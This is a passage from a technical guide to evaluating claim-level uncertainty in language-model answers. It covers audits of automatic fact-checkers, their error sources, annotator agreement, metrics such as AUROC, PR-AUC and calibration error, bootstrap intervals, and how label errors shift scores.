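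An audit should therefore report two error rates: the share of true claims marked incorrect and the share of false claims marked correct. Both are 10% in the example. If 400 of the 1,000 claims were false and both rates stayed at 10%, only 14% of the "incorrect" labels would be wrong.

### Designing the audit

A random sample may contain very few false claims. Fadeeva and colleagues had people check 200 claims from GPT-4's Arabic biographies, and only 15 were unsupported. If a fact-checker had accepted five of those 15, its estimated error rate on false claims would be 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 62%.

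It is better to sample from both label classes, for instance 150 claims that the fact-checker labelled correct and 150 that it labelled incorrect. The results then need weighting, because the sample no longer has the same mix of labels as the dataset. In the example above, the annotators would find that about 75 of the 150 claims labelled incorrect are true, and that about two of the 150 labelled correct are false. The fact-checker has therefore mislabelled 75 of the 223 true claims in the sample, or 34%. To get the rate for the whole dataset, the evaluator applies the result for each class to all the claims in that class. Half of the 180 claims labelled incorrect are true, so the fact-checker has mislabelled 90 of the 900 true claims, which gives the correct rate of 10%.

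The share of false claims marked correct is harder to estimate. If a check of 150 claims finds two errors, anywhere from one to 39 of the 820 claims labelled correct could be false, so that share could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. An evaluator who needs this rate should check several hundred claims labelled correct, even if most turn out to be fine.

Amatya and colleagues provide a good model for the rest of the procedure. They drew 300 claims, 50 from each of six models, half accepted and half rejected by VeriScore. They took at most one claim from each answer so that one bad biography couldn't dominate the sample. Two of the researchers independently labelled each claim "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell", using the prompt, the surrounding sentences and the retrieved evidence, but without seeing the automatic labels. An uncertainty evaluation should also hide the uncertainty scores,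 since an annotator who knows a method flagged a claim may look harder for a mistake.

The sources annotators may use determine what the audit measures. Amatya and colleagues let annotators use only the search results and article passages supplied with each claim, so their audit tested how well VeriScore judged evidence. It couldn't detect a true claim whose evidence the search had missed. To check both the search and the judgment, annotators can first judge the supplied evidence, then search for themselves if it doesn't settle the claim. Comparing the two verdicts shows whether an error came from the search or the judgment of the evidence.

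A third, more experienced person should settle disagreements between annotators and record the reason. Dropping the disputed claims probably makes the fact-checker look more accurate, because claims that divide people are likely to be difficult for a language model too. The evaluator should also keep the original verdicts to report how often the annotators agreed.

### Audits before 2025

Min and colleagues reported an error rate below 2% for FactScore in 2023. This was the difference between the automatic and human estimates of a model's share of supported claims, rather than the share of wrong labels. Opposite errors cancel out, so the rate can be low even when many individual labels are wrong.

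In 2024, Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with those of crowd workers on about 16,000 claims and found that they agreed on 72%. The researchers then examined 100 disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. If those cases were typical, the crowd workers had mislabelled about a fifth of all the claims. However, the crowd workers had labelled the claims, which came from Min and colleagues' biographies, using only Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web. Some of their apparent errors may have been true claims that Wikipedia didn't cover.

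Fadeeva and colleagues audited FactScore on about 100 claims from Vicuna 13b's English biographies, with two annotators per claim. FactScore's accuracy was 77.2%. They also treated its labels as a score and computed an AUROC of 0.72. Because FactScore gives only two verdicts, its AUROC is the average of the share of supported claims it accepted and the share of unsupported claims it rejected. The annotators called 70.1% of the claims supported. Together, these figures imply that FactScore rejected about 15% of the supported claims and accepted about 41% of the unsupported ones, and that more than a third of its "not supported" labels were wrong according to the annotators.

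These estimates are rough. The sample had only about 30 unsupported claims, so the true rate behind the 41% could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. Even so, the audit gives little reason to treat a FactScore label from that period as the truth about a single claim.

Fadeeva and colleagues report no comparable audit for Chinese, Arabic or Russian, where people did all the labelling. Vashurin and colleagues later automated the labelling in those languages too. A model may judge claims less accurately in one language than another, so each language needs its own audit. These audits could start by running the automatic pipeline on the claims Fadeeva and colleagues already had people label, which would require no new annotation.

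### Audits of newer fact-checkers

*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents FaStFact-Bench, a collection of 400 long answers in which people labelled the individual claims. It has 80 answers from each of five sets of prompts, including FactScore biographies and LongFact. The answers average 465 words, and the models that wrote them include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

Human annotators agreed with the FaStFact fact-checker on 92.9% of claims when verdicts were grouped as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Agreement was highest on HelloBench, a set of open-ended questions and writing tasks, at 96.0%. It was lowest on biographies, the kind of text that uncertainty papers use most, at 87.5%. When the verdicts also separated refuted claims from those lacking evidence, agreement on biographies fell to 68.7%.

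FaStFact's overall factuality score, which also accounts for the number of claims, was 0.780, close to the 0.792 based on human labels. The match is partly luck, because the score was about 0.16 too high on biographies and 0.11 too low on HelloBench. The agreement figures may also be somewhat too high. Wan and colleagues report how many of FaStFact's claims the annotators removed, added or revised, which suggests that the annotators started from the program's output. If they also saw its verdicts, those may have influenced their own.

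In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared several fact-checkers on 6,954 claims from FaStFact-Bench. They ran the older search-based systems with GPT-4.1 and also tested language models that judged claims without searching. The table gives the share of unsupported claims that each system labeled as supported, along with its macro-F1. Macro-F1 is an average over the two labels that is high only when a system finds most of the claims that deserve each label and rarely gives that label to other claims.

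| Fact-checker | Unsupported claims passed as supported | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| VeriScore | 50.3% | 60.9% |
| FIRE, which searches until it can decide | 48.1% | 69.3% |
| FactScore | 47.4% | 64.6% |
| VeriFastScore | 36.3% | 65.0% |
| EAVer, based on Qwen3 8B | 35.9% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 61.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 42.1% | 72.2% |
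| Qwen3 8B without search | 89.7% | 54.3% |

Even the best system accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher macro-F1 from memory than any of the five older search-based systems, so searching doesn't guarantee better labels. Qwen3 8B improved greatly after it was trained to search for evidence and weigh it.

The results for VeriScore look hard to reconcile with those of Amatya and colleagues, partly because the percentages measure different things. Among the claims on which two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false and a fact-checker accepts 850 true claims and 50 false ones, 94% of its acceptances are right even though it accepted half of the false claims.

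That doesn't explain the whole gap. For the untrained Llama model in Amatya and colleagues' study, VeriScore accepted about 68% of the claims in answers to general questions. If the audit percentages hold for those answers, VeriScore passed only about 9% of the unsupported claims and rejected about 15% of the supported ones. One likely reason for the rest of the gap is that the annotators had to rely on the supplied evidence. If a web page was wrong, VeriScore and the annotators could both accept a false claim that matched it, and the audit would count no error.

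The comparison by Zheng and colleagues has a different weakness. Each system divided the answers into its own claims, and a program paired these with the human-labelled ones if their spelling had a similarity of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Madonna was born in 1958" and "Madonna was born in Bay City" have a similarity of about 0.77, so the program could pair them if it found no closer match. A correct verdict on one claim could then count as an error on the other. Systems that divide text very differently from the human-labelled list are probably at a disadvantage. The table is therefore better evidence that false claims often get through than of each system's exact rate.

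### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from confusing people who share a name. The FactScore list includes "Diego Suarez (garden designer)", but a claim taken from his biography may keep only the name. A web search can then return pages about other people called Diego Suarez, or about the city in Madagascar that once had that name, and these pages could make a false claim look supported or a true one look refuted. Amatya and colleagues told their annotators to treat such evidence as neither supporting nor contradicting the claim. Giving the fact-checker the same rule, along with the original question, should help it avoid these errors.

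In other cases the evidence exists but the judge doesn't receive it. Wan and colleagues found that the search snippets many fact-checkers use averaged about 24 words, while the full pages averaged more than 7,000. A snippet often breaks off before the relevant fact. A judge without evidence will usually reject a claim, so missing passages mostly cause true claims to be labeled "incorrect".

A judge can also misread the evidence it is given. Zheng and colleagues give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so relevant pages contain both years and the judge can easily confuse them. FactScore also accepted the claim that Van Gogh was a pastor, although the Wikipedia passage that Fadeeva and colleagues quote describes him failing a theology entrance exam.

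Misreading may be most common for facts that seem familiar. Zheng and colleagues' system rates its confidence in each claim before deciding whether to search. It was right about 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 67.3% of medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that half-familiar claims lead to broad searches, while an unusual name or technical term brings up more specific pages. The figures are from the VeriFastScore test set, whose labels probably come from another fact-checker rather than from people.

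Outdated pages cause errors when the facts have changed. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) evaluates answers about politics and current events, where this is a constant risk. Its annotators received the date of each answer and judged the claims by what was known then. An audit done months after the labelling needs the same rule, because annotators may otherwise mark the fact-checker wrong for accepting a claim that was true at the time.

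The judge may also label a claim from memory instead of using the evidence. FaStFact allows this by design to reduce the number of searches. Its language model gives a verdict on each claim as it extracts the claim, and the program skips the search if the verdict is definite and the model assigned it a high enough probability. An audit of such a system should report separate error rates for claims labelled with and without a search. If most errors come from claims labelled without a search, raising the probability threshold is a simple fix. Reducing errors made after a search requires better evidence or a better judge.

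Finally, some items have no right label because they aren't claims. In Amatya and colleagues' sample of 300 items, both annotators rejected 24 for this reason. VeriScore had extracted bare song titles such as "One Moment More" from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and labelled them supported. Evaluators should remove such items and report how many they removed.

### How far people agree

Human verdicts contain errors too. Fadeeva and colleagues list "Sagan was a prolific writer" as a FactScore mistake because FactScore accepted the claim and the human label was "not supported". The passage given as evidence only introduces Carl Sagan as an astronomer and science communicator, which neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. Sagan wrote, co-wrote or edited more than 20 books, so FactScore's label seems more accurate. CCP gave the claim an uncertainty score of 0.001, which is sensible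 but counts against CCP when the human label is treated as correct.

Fadeeva and colleagues count a claim as supported only if both annotators accept it, which can add to this problem. If each annotator independently rejects 5% of true claims by mistake, almost 10% of true claims will be marked as unsupported. A third opinion on disputed claims would remove many of these errors.

Reports of human agreement usually correct for chance, because two people who mostly answer "supported" will often agree without reading anything. Cohen's kappa does this for two annotators:

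$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means two annotators agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. If each marks 90% of claims as supported, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and also works with more than two annotators.

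Amatya and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.50. VeriScore agreed with one of them on 80% and with the other on 75%, about as often as they agreed with each other. An audit with a single annotator therefore couldn't have separated VeriScore's mistakes from the annotator's. VeriScore was 84% accurate on claims where the annotators agreed, but that figure excludes about a fifth of the claims both had judged, which were probably the harder ones.

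Professional expertise doesn't solve the problem. Wilde and colleagues recruited specialists with fact-checking experience to label about 300 claims, of which about 20% were unsupported. The specialists' alpha was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51). If each specialist marked about a fifth of the claims as unsupported, they agreed on about 80% of them. Raw agreement was therefore probably similar to that in the VeriScore audit, and the chance-corrected figure is lower partly because a smaller share of the claims was unsupported.

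The same project also had experts judge whether answers to political questions were neutral. They reached an alpha of 0.72, so they agreed more on neutrality than on facts. One reason may be that the neutrality rules were a detailed flowchart, while many factual disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly describe the UN Security Council's structure as having a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether it covers "most" states.

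Wilde and colleagues had senior experts settle the disagreements, then compared the results with the verdicts of an AI judge that could search the web. The judge had a macro-F1 of 0.69 and was much more reliable when it confirmed claims than when it called them false. Going by the published averages, about nine in ten of its confirmations were right, compared with roughly half of its "false" verdicts. VeriScore had a milder version of the same weakness.

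Part of this difference comes from the annotators' instructions, which allowed them to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it and required them to mark ambiguous claims true. A judge that requires positive support will reject many claims that this rule accepts. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the annotators had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity or technical problem. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force.

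Wilde and colleagues add these cases to the "false" verdicts that the experts had confirmed, and estimate that about 85% of the fact-checker's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. This measure is generous, because a defensible verdict can still be wrong. The review also covered only cases where the fact-checker was stricter than the experts, so it could reveal claims that the experts had wrongly accepted but not false claims that both had missed. Still, the result is a good reason to re-examine disagreements before counting them all as the fact-checker's mistakes.

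An audit should state its rule for doubtful claims as clearly as its sample size. The Sagan claim is "incorrect" under Fadeeva and colleagues' strict rule, but would be "true" under the rule in *NewsBench* unless someone found evidence against it. The same fact-checker would therefore have different error rates in the two audits, even if the annotators made no mistakes.

### When the audit stops applying

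An audit of a fact-checker covers only one combination of claims, evidence and judge. Amatya and colleagues show how much the results can change when one of these changes. They tried to reproduce five published methods for training language models to be more factual, and compared the trained models with the original Llama model using the same prompts and fact-checker. Choices in the evaluation changed the scores more than the training did. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any method. In the common comparison, the only significant improvements were a small gain for one model and a gain for another that was an artefact of its extremely short answers.

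Changing the evidence had a particularly large effect. When the researchers checked the biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for every model that gave long answers. The two sources led to the same verdict for only about three-quarters of these models' claims. Two trained models also moved from below the original model in the ranking to above it.

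The fact-checker's errors also differed between Wikipedia and web evidence. Where the annotators agreed on what the Wikipedia passages showed, the fact-checker was correct on 76% of the claims it accepted and 78% of those it rejected. With web evidence, the figures were 97% and 65%. An evaluator who applied the web-search error rates to Wikipedia-based labels would greatly underestimate how many accepted claims were unsupported.

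When the researchers scored the same answers twice with the same setup, VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. A team that extracts claims again therefore has to check that its old audit still covers the new claims.

In the audit of the relevance filter, among claims on which both annotators agreed, the language model was right about 99% of those it kept as relevant but only 55% of those it removed. Almost half of the removed claims therefore belonged in the evaluation. Auditors who sample only the kept claims would miss this, so they should also check some of the removed ones.

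## Computing and reading the metrics

Once the labels are final, a short program computes the metrics from them and the uncertainty scores. The choice of metric can change which method ranks first, because each metric measures something different.

| Metric | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | How often does an incorrect claim from any answer score higher than a correct claim from any answer? |
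| Within-response AUROC | How often does this happen when both claims come from the same answer? |
| PR-AUC | How many of the claims at the top of the uncertainty ranking are really incorrect? |
| Expected calibration error | Are about 30% of the claims with a score of 0.3 incorrect? |
| Brier score | How far is each score from its claim's label? |
| Share caught at a 10% false-alarm rate | How many incorrect claims does a product find if it may flag one correct claim in ten? |

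### Pooled and within-response AUROC

Suppose a model writes two biographies of ten claims each. In a celebrity's biography, nine claims are correct and one is incorrect, and the method gives all ten an uncertainty score of 0.1. In an obscure engineer's biography, one claim is correct and the other nine are incorrect, and all ten get 0.8. Pooled AUROC compares each of the ten incorrect claims from both biographies with each of the ten correct ones.

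| Incorrect claim is about | Correct claim is about | Pairs | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| the engineer | the celebrity | 81 | 81 |
| the celebrity | the celebrity | 9 (all ties) | 4.5 |
| the engineer | the engineer | 9 (all ties) | 4.5 |
| the celebrity | the engineer | 1 | 0 |

The total is 90 out of 100, so pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within-response AUROC is 0.5 for both biographies, because every pair within each one is tied. The scores correctly mark the engineer's biography as less reliable, but they don't help a reader find the one mistake in the celebrity's biography. The numbers come from an example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which scores whole responses to exam questions instead of claims.

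Pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two parts, as *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows for repeated attempts at the same problem:

$$\text{pooled} = \lambda \times \text{within} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{between}$$

For claims, λ is the share of pairs in which both claims come from the same answer, and "between" is the AUROC for all other pairs. In the example, λ is 0.18. In a test with 100 answers of similar length, it is about 0.01, so pooled AUROC depends almost entirely on comparisons between different answers.

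A method can have a fairly good pooled AUROC and still be useless for ranking claims within an answer. Zhou and colleagues sampled many responses to each question in mathematics and science tests. For Qwen3 8B, a score based on the probability of the most likely token had a pooled AUROC of 0.728. When only responses to the same question were compared, the AUROC was 0.479, slightly worse than chance. Claims in a biography may behave differently, but their pooled AUROC also mixes comparisons within an answer with comparisons between answers.

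The gap between the two metrics also depends on the questions. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares three detectors that can give different scores to responses to the same question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, one of the three, HARP, did noticeably worse within questions than in the pooled test. On a second dataset, all three had similar pooled and within-question results. The paper's other detectors give one score per question, so their within-question AUROC is always 0.5.

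A quick check is to replace each claim's score with the average score of all claims in its answer and recompute the pooled AUROC. If the AUROC barely falls, the method is mostly separating reliable answers from unreliable ones.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* explains why the same kind of baseline fails when it is built from the labels, by scoring each claim with the share of incorrect claims in the rest of its answer. If three claims out of ten are incorrect, each incorrect claim gets 2/9 and each correct one gets 3/9, so within-response AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5.

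Within-response AUROC is defined only for answers that contain both correct and incorrect claims. This excludes biographies with no errors and those like Rory Byrne's, in which every claim was false. A paper should report how many answers remain and ideally also compute pooled AUROC on only those answers. Otherwise, part of the gap between pooled and within-response AUROC may come from the excluded answers.

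The evaluator also has to choose how to average across answers. Weighting every answer equally suits a reader who will see one answer at a time. If every pair of correct and incorrect claims has equal weight instead, long answers with an even mix of labels count more. An answer with ten incorrect and ten correct claims has 100 pairs, while one with a single incorrect claim among 20 has 19. For Gemma 4 26B, Zhou and colleagues found that a score based on the gap between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely had an average AUROC of 0.568 with equal weight per question and 0.498 with equal weight per pair.

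Some papers call these metrics "macro" and "micro" AUROC, but the meanings of these names vary. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* uses "macro-AUROC" for the pooled version and "micro-AUROC" for the within-response version. Machine-learning papers more commonly do the reverse, using "macro" for an average over groups and "micro" for everything pooled.

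The paper credits its terms to Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), whose method, *CLUE*, scores the individual ideas in an answer. *CLUE* reports both macro-AUROC and micro-AUROC without saying which one is pooled. On questions from an online forum, the macro-AUROC was 0.871 and the micro-AUROC was 0.795. Depending on which one is pooled, the method was either better or worse at comparing ideas within a question than across questions. A paper that uses these terms should define them where the results appear.

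Pooled AUROC suits a service that applies one threshold to all its answers, because such a service needs scores that are comparable across answers. Within-response AUROC suits a tool that highlights the most doubtful claims in the text a user is reading. Within-response AUROC can be low. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* reports values between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models on the smallest units in its tasks, such as single numbers in a matrix.

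### PR-AUC and the share of incorrect claims

PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. If a method flags every claim whose uncertainty is above some threshold, precision is the share of flagged claims that are incorrect, and recall is the share of incorrect claims that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. A common way to compute PR-AUC is to rank the claims from most to least uncertain and average the precision at each incorrect claim.

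In the six-claim example from the first section, the incorrect claims ranked first and third. Precision is 1/1 at the first incorrect claim and 2/3 at the second, so PR-AUC is about 0.83. Suppose every correct claim appears twice. AUROC is still 0.875, because this doubles both the number of pairs in the right order and the total number of pairs. But the second incorrect claim now ranks fourth, where precision is 2/4, so PR-AUC falls to 0.75.

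The chance level for the area under the precision-recall curve also changes. Random scores flag a random selection of claims, so precision at any threshold equals, on average, the share of incorrect claims in the whole set. The curve is then a flat line at that height, and the area under it equals the same share. Chance is therefore 0.33 for the original six claims and 0.20 after doubling the correct ones, while for AUROC it is 0.5 in both cases.

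Results from Vashurin and colleagues show how misleading a comparison between models can be.

| Text | Share labelled incorrect | Method | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7B | 0.205 | CCP | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| English, Mistral 7B | 0.205 | Product of probabilities | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 0.586 | Product of probabilities | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 0.586 | Perplexity | 0.48 | 0.63 |

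Perplexity ranks claims in the Russian text slightly worse than chance, yet its PR-AUC there is well above CCP's on the English text. Most of the difference comes from the high share of incorrect claims in the Russian text, which may be a labelling problem.

No simple correction makes such figures comparable. The product of probabilities scores 1.6 times the chance level in English and 1.3 times in Russian, which suggests it works better in English. But it covers 16% of the distance from chance to a perfect score in English and 37% in Russian, which suggests the opposite.

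PR-AUC can be compared directly between methods on the same claims, because the chance level is the same for all of them. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about medical images, compares PR-AUC only within the same set of claims. Its five models gave false answers between 44.1% and 76.5% of the time. For the model with the highest rate, one detector had a PR-AUC of 0.73, which is below the chance level of 0.765.

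PR-AUC is most informative when incorrect claims are rare, because a few false alarms near the top of the ranking lower it much more than they lower AUROC. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports PR-AUC because few of the tokens in a typical response are wrong. But the paper pools tokens only from responses that contain an error, so neither its AUROC nor its PR-AUC counts false alarms in fully correct responses. A claim-level evaluation that leaves out such responses would also miss these false alarms.

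Papers should also state which class they treat as positive, because the PR-AUC of random scores depends on it. If correct claims are the positive class and make up 80% of the set, random scores get a PR-AUC of about 0.80.

### Calibration

If a product tells readers that a claim has a 30% chance of being wrong, the number itself has to be right, not just the order of the scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) tests this by sorting claims into bins with similar scores:

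$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \, \left| \bar{u}_b - e_b \right|$$

Here *n*ᵇ is the number of claims in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of claims, *ū*ᵇ is the bin's average uncertainty score and *e*ᵇ is its share of incorrect claims. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims have scores between 0.3 and 0.4, with an average of 0.35, and 90 of them are incorrect. The share of incorrect claims is 0.45, so the gap between it and the average score is 0.10. The bin holds a fifth of the claims, so it adds 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the ECE. The ECE is 0 when every bin's average score equals its share of incorrect claims.

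The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and label, and it needs no bins. For uncertainty scores, the label is 1 if the claim is incorrect and 0 if it is correct. If all 200 claims in the bin score 0.35 and 45% are incorrect, each incorrect claim adds 0.65² = 0.4225 and each correct one adds 0.35² = 0.1225, for an average of 0.2575. Changing every score to 0.45 would match the error rate but only lower the average to 0.2475. The remaining error is there because the method gives correct and incorrect claims the same score. The Brier score therefore increases with both poor calibration and poor separation.

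A method can rank claims well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every uncertainty score, for example, leaves AUROC unchanged but makes the scores wrong as probabilities. In the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, PageRank had the best AUROC for Gemini-2.5-Pro on the science and geography questions, at 0.67, but its ECE was consistently above 0.6. PageRank values add up to 1 over the whole network of claims and answers, so with dozens of claims, each gets a confidence of a few hundredths at most. Most of the claims are correct, so these confidences are far too low.

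A method can be well calibrated without being able to tell correct claims from incorrect ones. If 25% of claims are incorrect, a method that gives every claim an uncertainty score of 0.25 has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. On an easier set with 5% incorrect claims, a constant score of 0.05 gives a Brier score of 0.0475. A low Brier score may therefore only mean that the questions were easy, so papers should report the constant-score baseline beside it.

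A model's accuracy can also change its ECE. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* compares models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning improved both accuracy and ECE but lowered AUROC by about 23%. In a statistical analysis, the higher accuracy explained the better ECE, and reasoning had no significant further effect. This makes sense for overconfident models. If a model always reports 95% confidence, its ECE improves when its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, even though its confidence is no more informative.

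Evaluators can correct poor calibration by learning a conversion from scores to probabilities on a separate set of answers. The simplest conversion groups the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of incorrect claims in its bin. In the same paper, this gave the lowest ECE but made the ranking worse, because claims in the same bin become ties and a bin of higher scores can end up with a lower probability than the bin below it.

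Vashurin and colleagues recommend isotonic regression instead, which fits a curve that never reverses the order of the scores. In their tests on short answers, translations and summaries, it improved calibration without making the ranking noticeably worse. For claims, the curve must be fitted on answers that are not in the test set.

### Operating points

AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag most of the correct claims, but a product uses only one. To get a useful figure for a single threshold, the evaluator sets it to flag the 10% of correct claims with the highest uncertainty scores, then calculates the share of incorrect claims it flags.

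Two methods with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of the incorrect claims at a fixed false-alarm rate. Suppose method 1 puts half of the incorrect claims at the top of the uncertainty ranking and mixes the other half randomly with the correct claims. Method 2 puts half of the correct claims at the bottom and mixes all the other claims randomly. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a 10% false-alarm rate, method 1 catches 55% of the incorrect claims and method 2 catches only 20%. Method 1 is much better for highlighting errors, while method 2 is better for finding claims that don't need checking.

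How often a flag is right depends on the share of claims that are incorrect, so the false-alarm rate alone doesn't show it. If 200 of 1,000 claims are incorrect, method 1 flags 110 of them along with 80 correct claims, so 58% of its flags are right. If only 50 are incorrect, it flags about 28 of them along with 95 correct claims, so only 22% of its flags are right, and readers would soon learn to ignore them.

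Some products delete uncertain claims instead of flagging them. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the more uncertain half of the claims in Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this deletes about 23 of the 28 incorrect ones and 27 of the 72 correct ones, so the text loses more than a third of its correct content. A paper that reports the gain in accuracy should also report this loss.

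The prediction rejection ratio summarizes such deletions over all cut-offs. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* found it almost perfectly correlated with AUROC, so a results table rarely needs both. Reporting performance at a specific cut-off adds more information than reporting the second metric.

### Confidence intervals

Because claims from one answer tend to be right or wrong together, standard formulas that treat them as independent give intervals that are too narrow. The usual remedy is the bootstrap, with whole answers as the unit:

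1. From a test with 500 answers, draw 500 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some answers will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the claims from each drawn answer, with their scores and labels, and compute the metric.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

If the test includes several answers to each prompt, as *IUQ* does, the evaluator should draw prompts and keep all their answers together.

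To compare two methods, the evaluator computes both methods' scores on every resample and records the difference. Suppose one method has an AUROC of 0.76 (interval 0.72 to 0.80) and the other has 0.74 (interval 0.70 to 0.78). The difference may be real even though the intervals overlap. Both methods do badly when a resample contains many hard answers, so the difference between them may vary much less than either score. If the difference stays between 0.01 and 0.03 in 95% of resamples, the first method is probably better on this kind of text.

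Even a large test can leave the ranking of detectors uncertain if one label is rare. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) put 200 trivia questions to each of two small models, which answered only 12 and 5 correctly. The intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, and the paper could not separate the best detector from the runners-up for either model. A simple word-overlap baseline scored highest for one model, and a more elaborate method scored highest for the other. In a claim-level test, the number of answers that contain an incorrect claim is usually the count to check.

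Small tests are also sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how AUROC is calculated. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) trains detectors by cross-validation, which divides the questions into parts and tests each part with a detector trained on the others. Its test of long answers has only 30 questions. Averaging the AUROC of the separate parts puts the Gated Hybrid detector first, at 0.731. Pooling all the scores before computing AUROC puts a different detector first, at 0.728, and Gated Hybrid falls to 0.688. Pooling assumes that scores from separately trained detectors are on the same scale, which may not be true.

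*PARALLAX* (2026) applies two checks besides the bootstrap to every AUROC above 0.85, because an interval can't show whether a method relies on a shortcut. It shuffles the labels 30 times, which should bring the average AUROC close to 0.5, and compares the method with a baseline that uses only surface features of the text. A gap of less than 0.05 between the method and this baseline is a warning sign. For claims, even a baseline as crude as word count is worth running.

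### What a results table should contain

Each combination of model and question set needs its own rows.

| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Size of the test | the number of answers, claims and incorrect claims, and the share of incorrect claims |
| Pooled AUROC | the value with an interval from resampling whole answers or prompts |
| Within-response AUROC | the value and its interval, the number of answers with both labels, and whether answers or pairs have equal weight |
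| PR-AUC | the value next to its chance level, with incorrect claims as the class to find |
| Calibration, if the scores are meant as probabilities | ECE with the number of bins, the Brier score next to that of a constant score, and any conversion of the scores |
| Operating point | the share of incorrect claims caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, and the share of flags that are right |
| Comparison | each method's difference from a simple baseline, with an interval from the same resamples |

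The product of token probabilities is a good baseline when the model's probabilities are available. Vashurin and colleagues found it hard to beat on many tasks and criticize papers that leave it out. It also helps to publish the prompt, answer, label and every method's score for each claim, one claim per line, so that readers can compute a metric the paper omitted or recompute every metric after correcting a label.

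## How label errors change scores and reorder methods

One wrong label can raise or lower AUROC, depending on the uncertainty score of the mislabelled claim. The six claims from the first section show both effects. The incorrect claims score 0.9 and 0.4 and the correct ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. If a fact-checker wrongly marks one of the correct claims as incorrect, there are three claims with each label, which makes nine pairs.

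| Score of the mislabelled claim | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The uncertainty scores are the same in every column. Marking the correct claim at 0.6 as incorrect hides the method's only mistake and raises its AUROC to 1.0. If the error falls on the correct claim at 0.1 instead, the AUROC drops even though that claim's low uncertainty score was appropriate. Marking the incorrect claim at 0.4 as correct also raises the AUROC to 1.0.

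A real evaluation may contain hundreds of label errors. Their effect depends on how many there are, which class they affect, and whether they tend to occur on claims with particular scores.

### Errors unrelated to the score

The simplest case is a fact-checker whose mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty scores. The true claims it rejects then have the same spread of scores as the true claims it accepts, and likewise for false claims. Let *A* be the method's true AUROC, *u* the share of claims labelled incorrect that really are incorrect, and *v* the share of claims labelled correct that are really incorrect. A pair made of one claim with each label belongs to one of four groups:

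| Claim labelled incorrect is really | Claim labelled correct is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first claim scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| incorrect | correct | *u*(1 − *v*) | *A* |
| incorrect | incorrect | *uv* | 0.5 |
| correct | correct | (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*) | 0.5 |
| correct | incorrect | (1 − *u*)*v* | 1 − *A* |

In the two middle rows both claims are equally true or equally false, so either is as likely as the other to score higher. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

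$$\text{observed AUROC} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(u - v)$$

Label errors of this kind multiply the distance between every method's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor, *u* − *v*, on average. In the six-claim example with one correct claim mislabelled, *u* is 2/3 and *v* is 0, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.375 × 2/3 = 0.75, the average of the four AUROCs in the first table.

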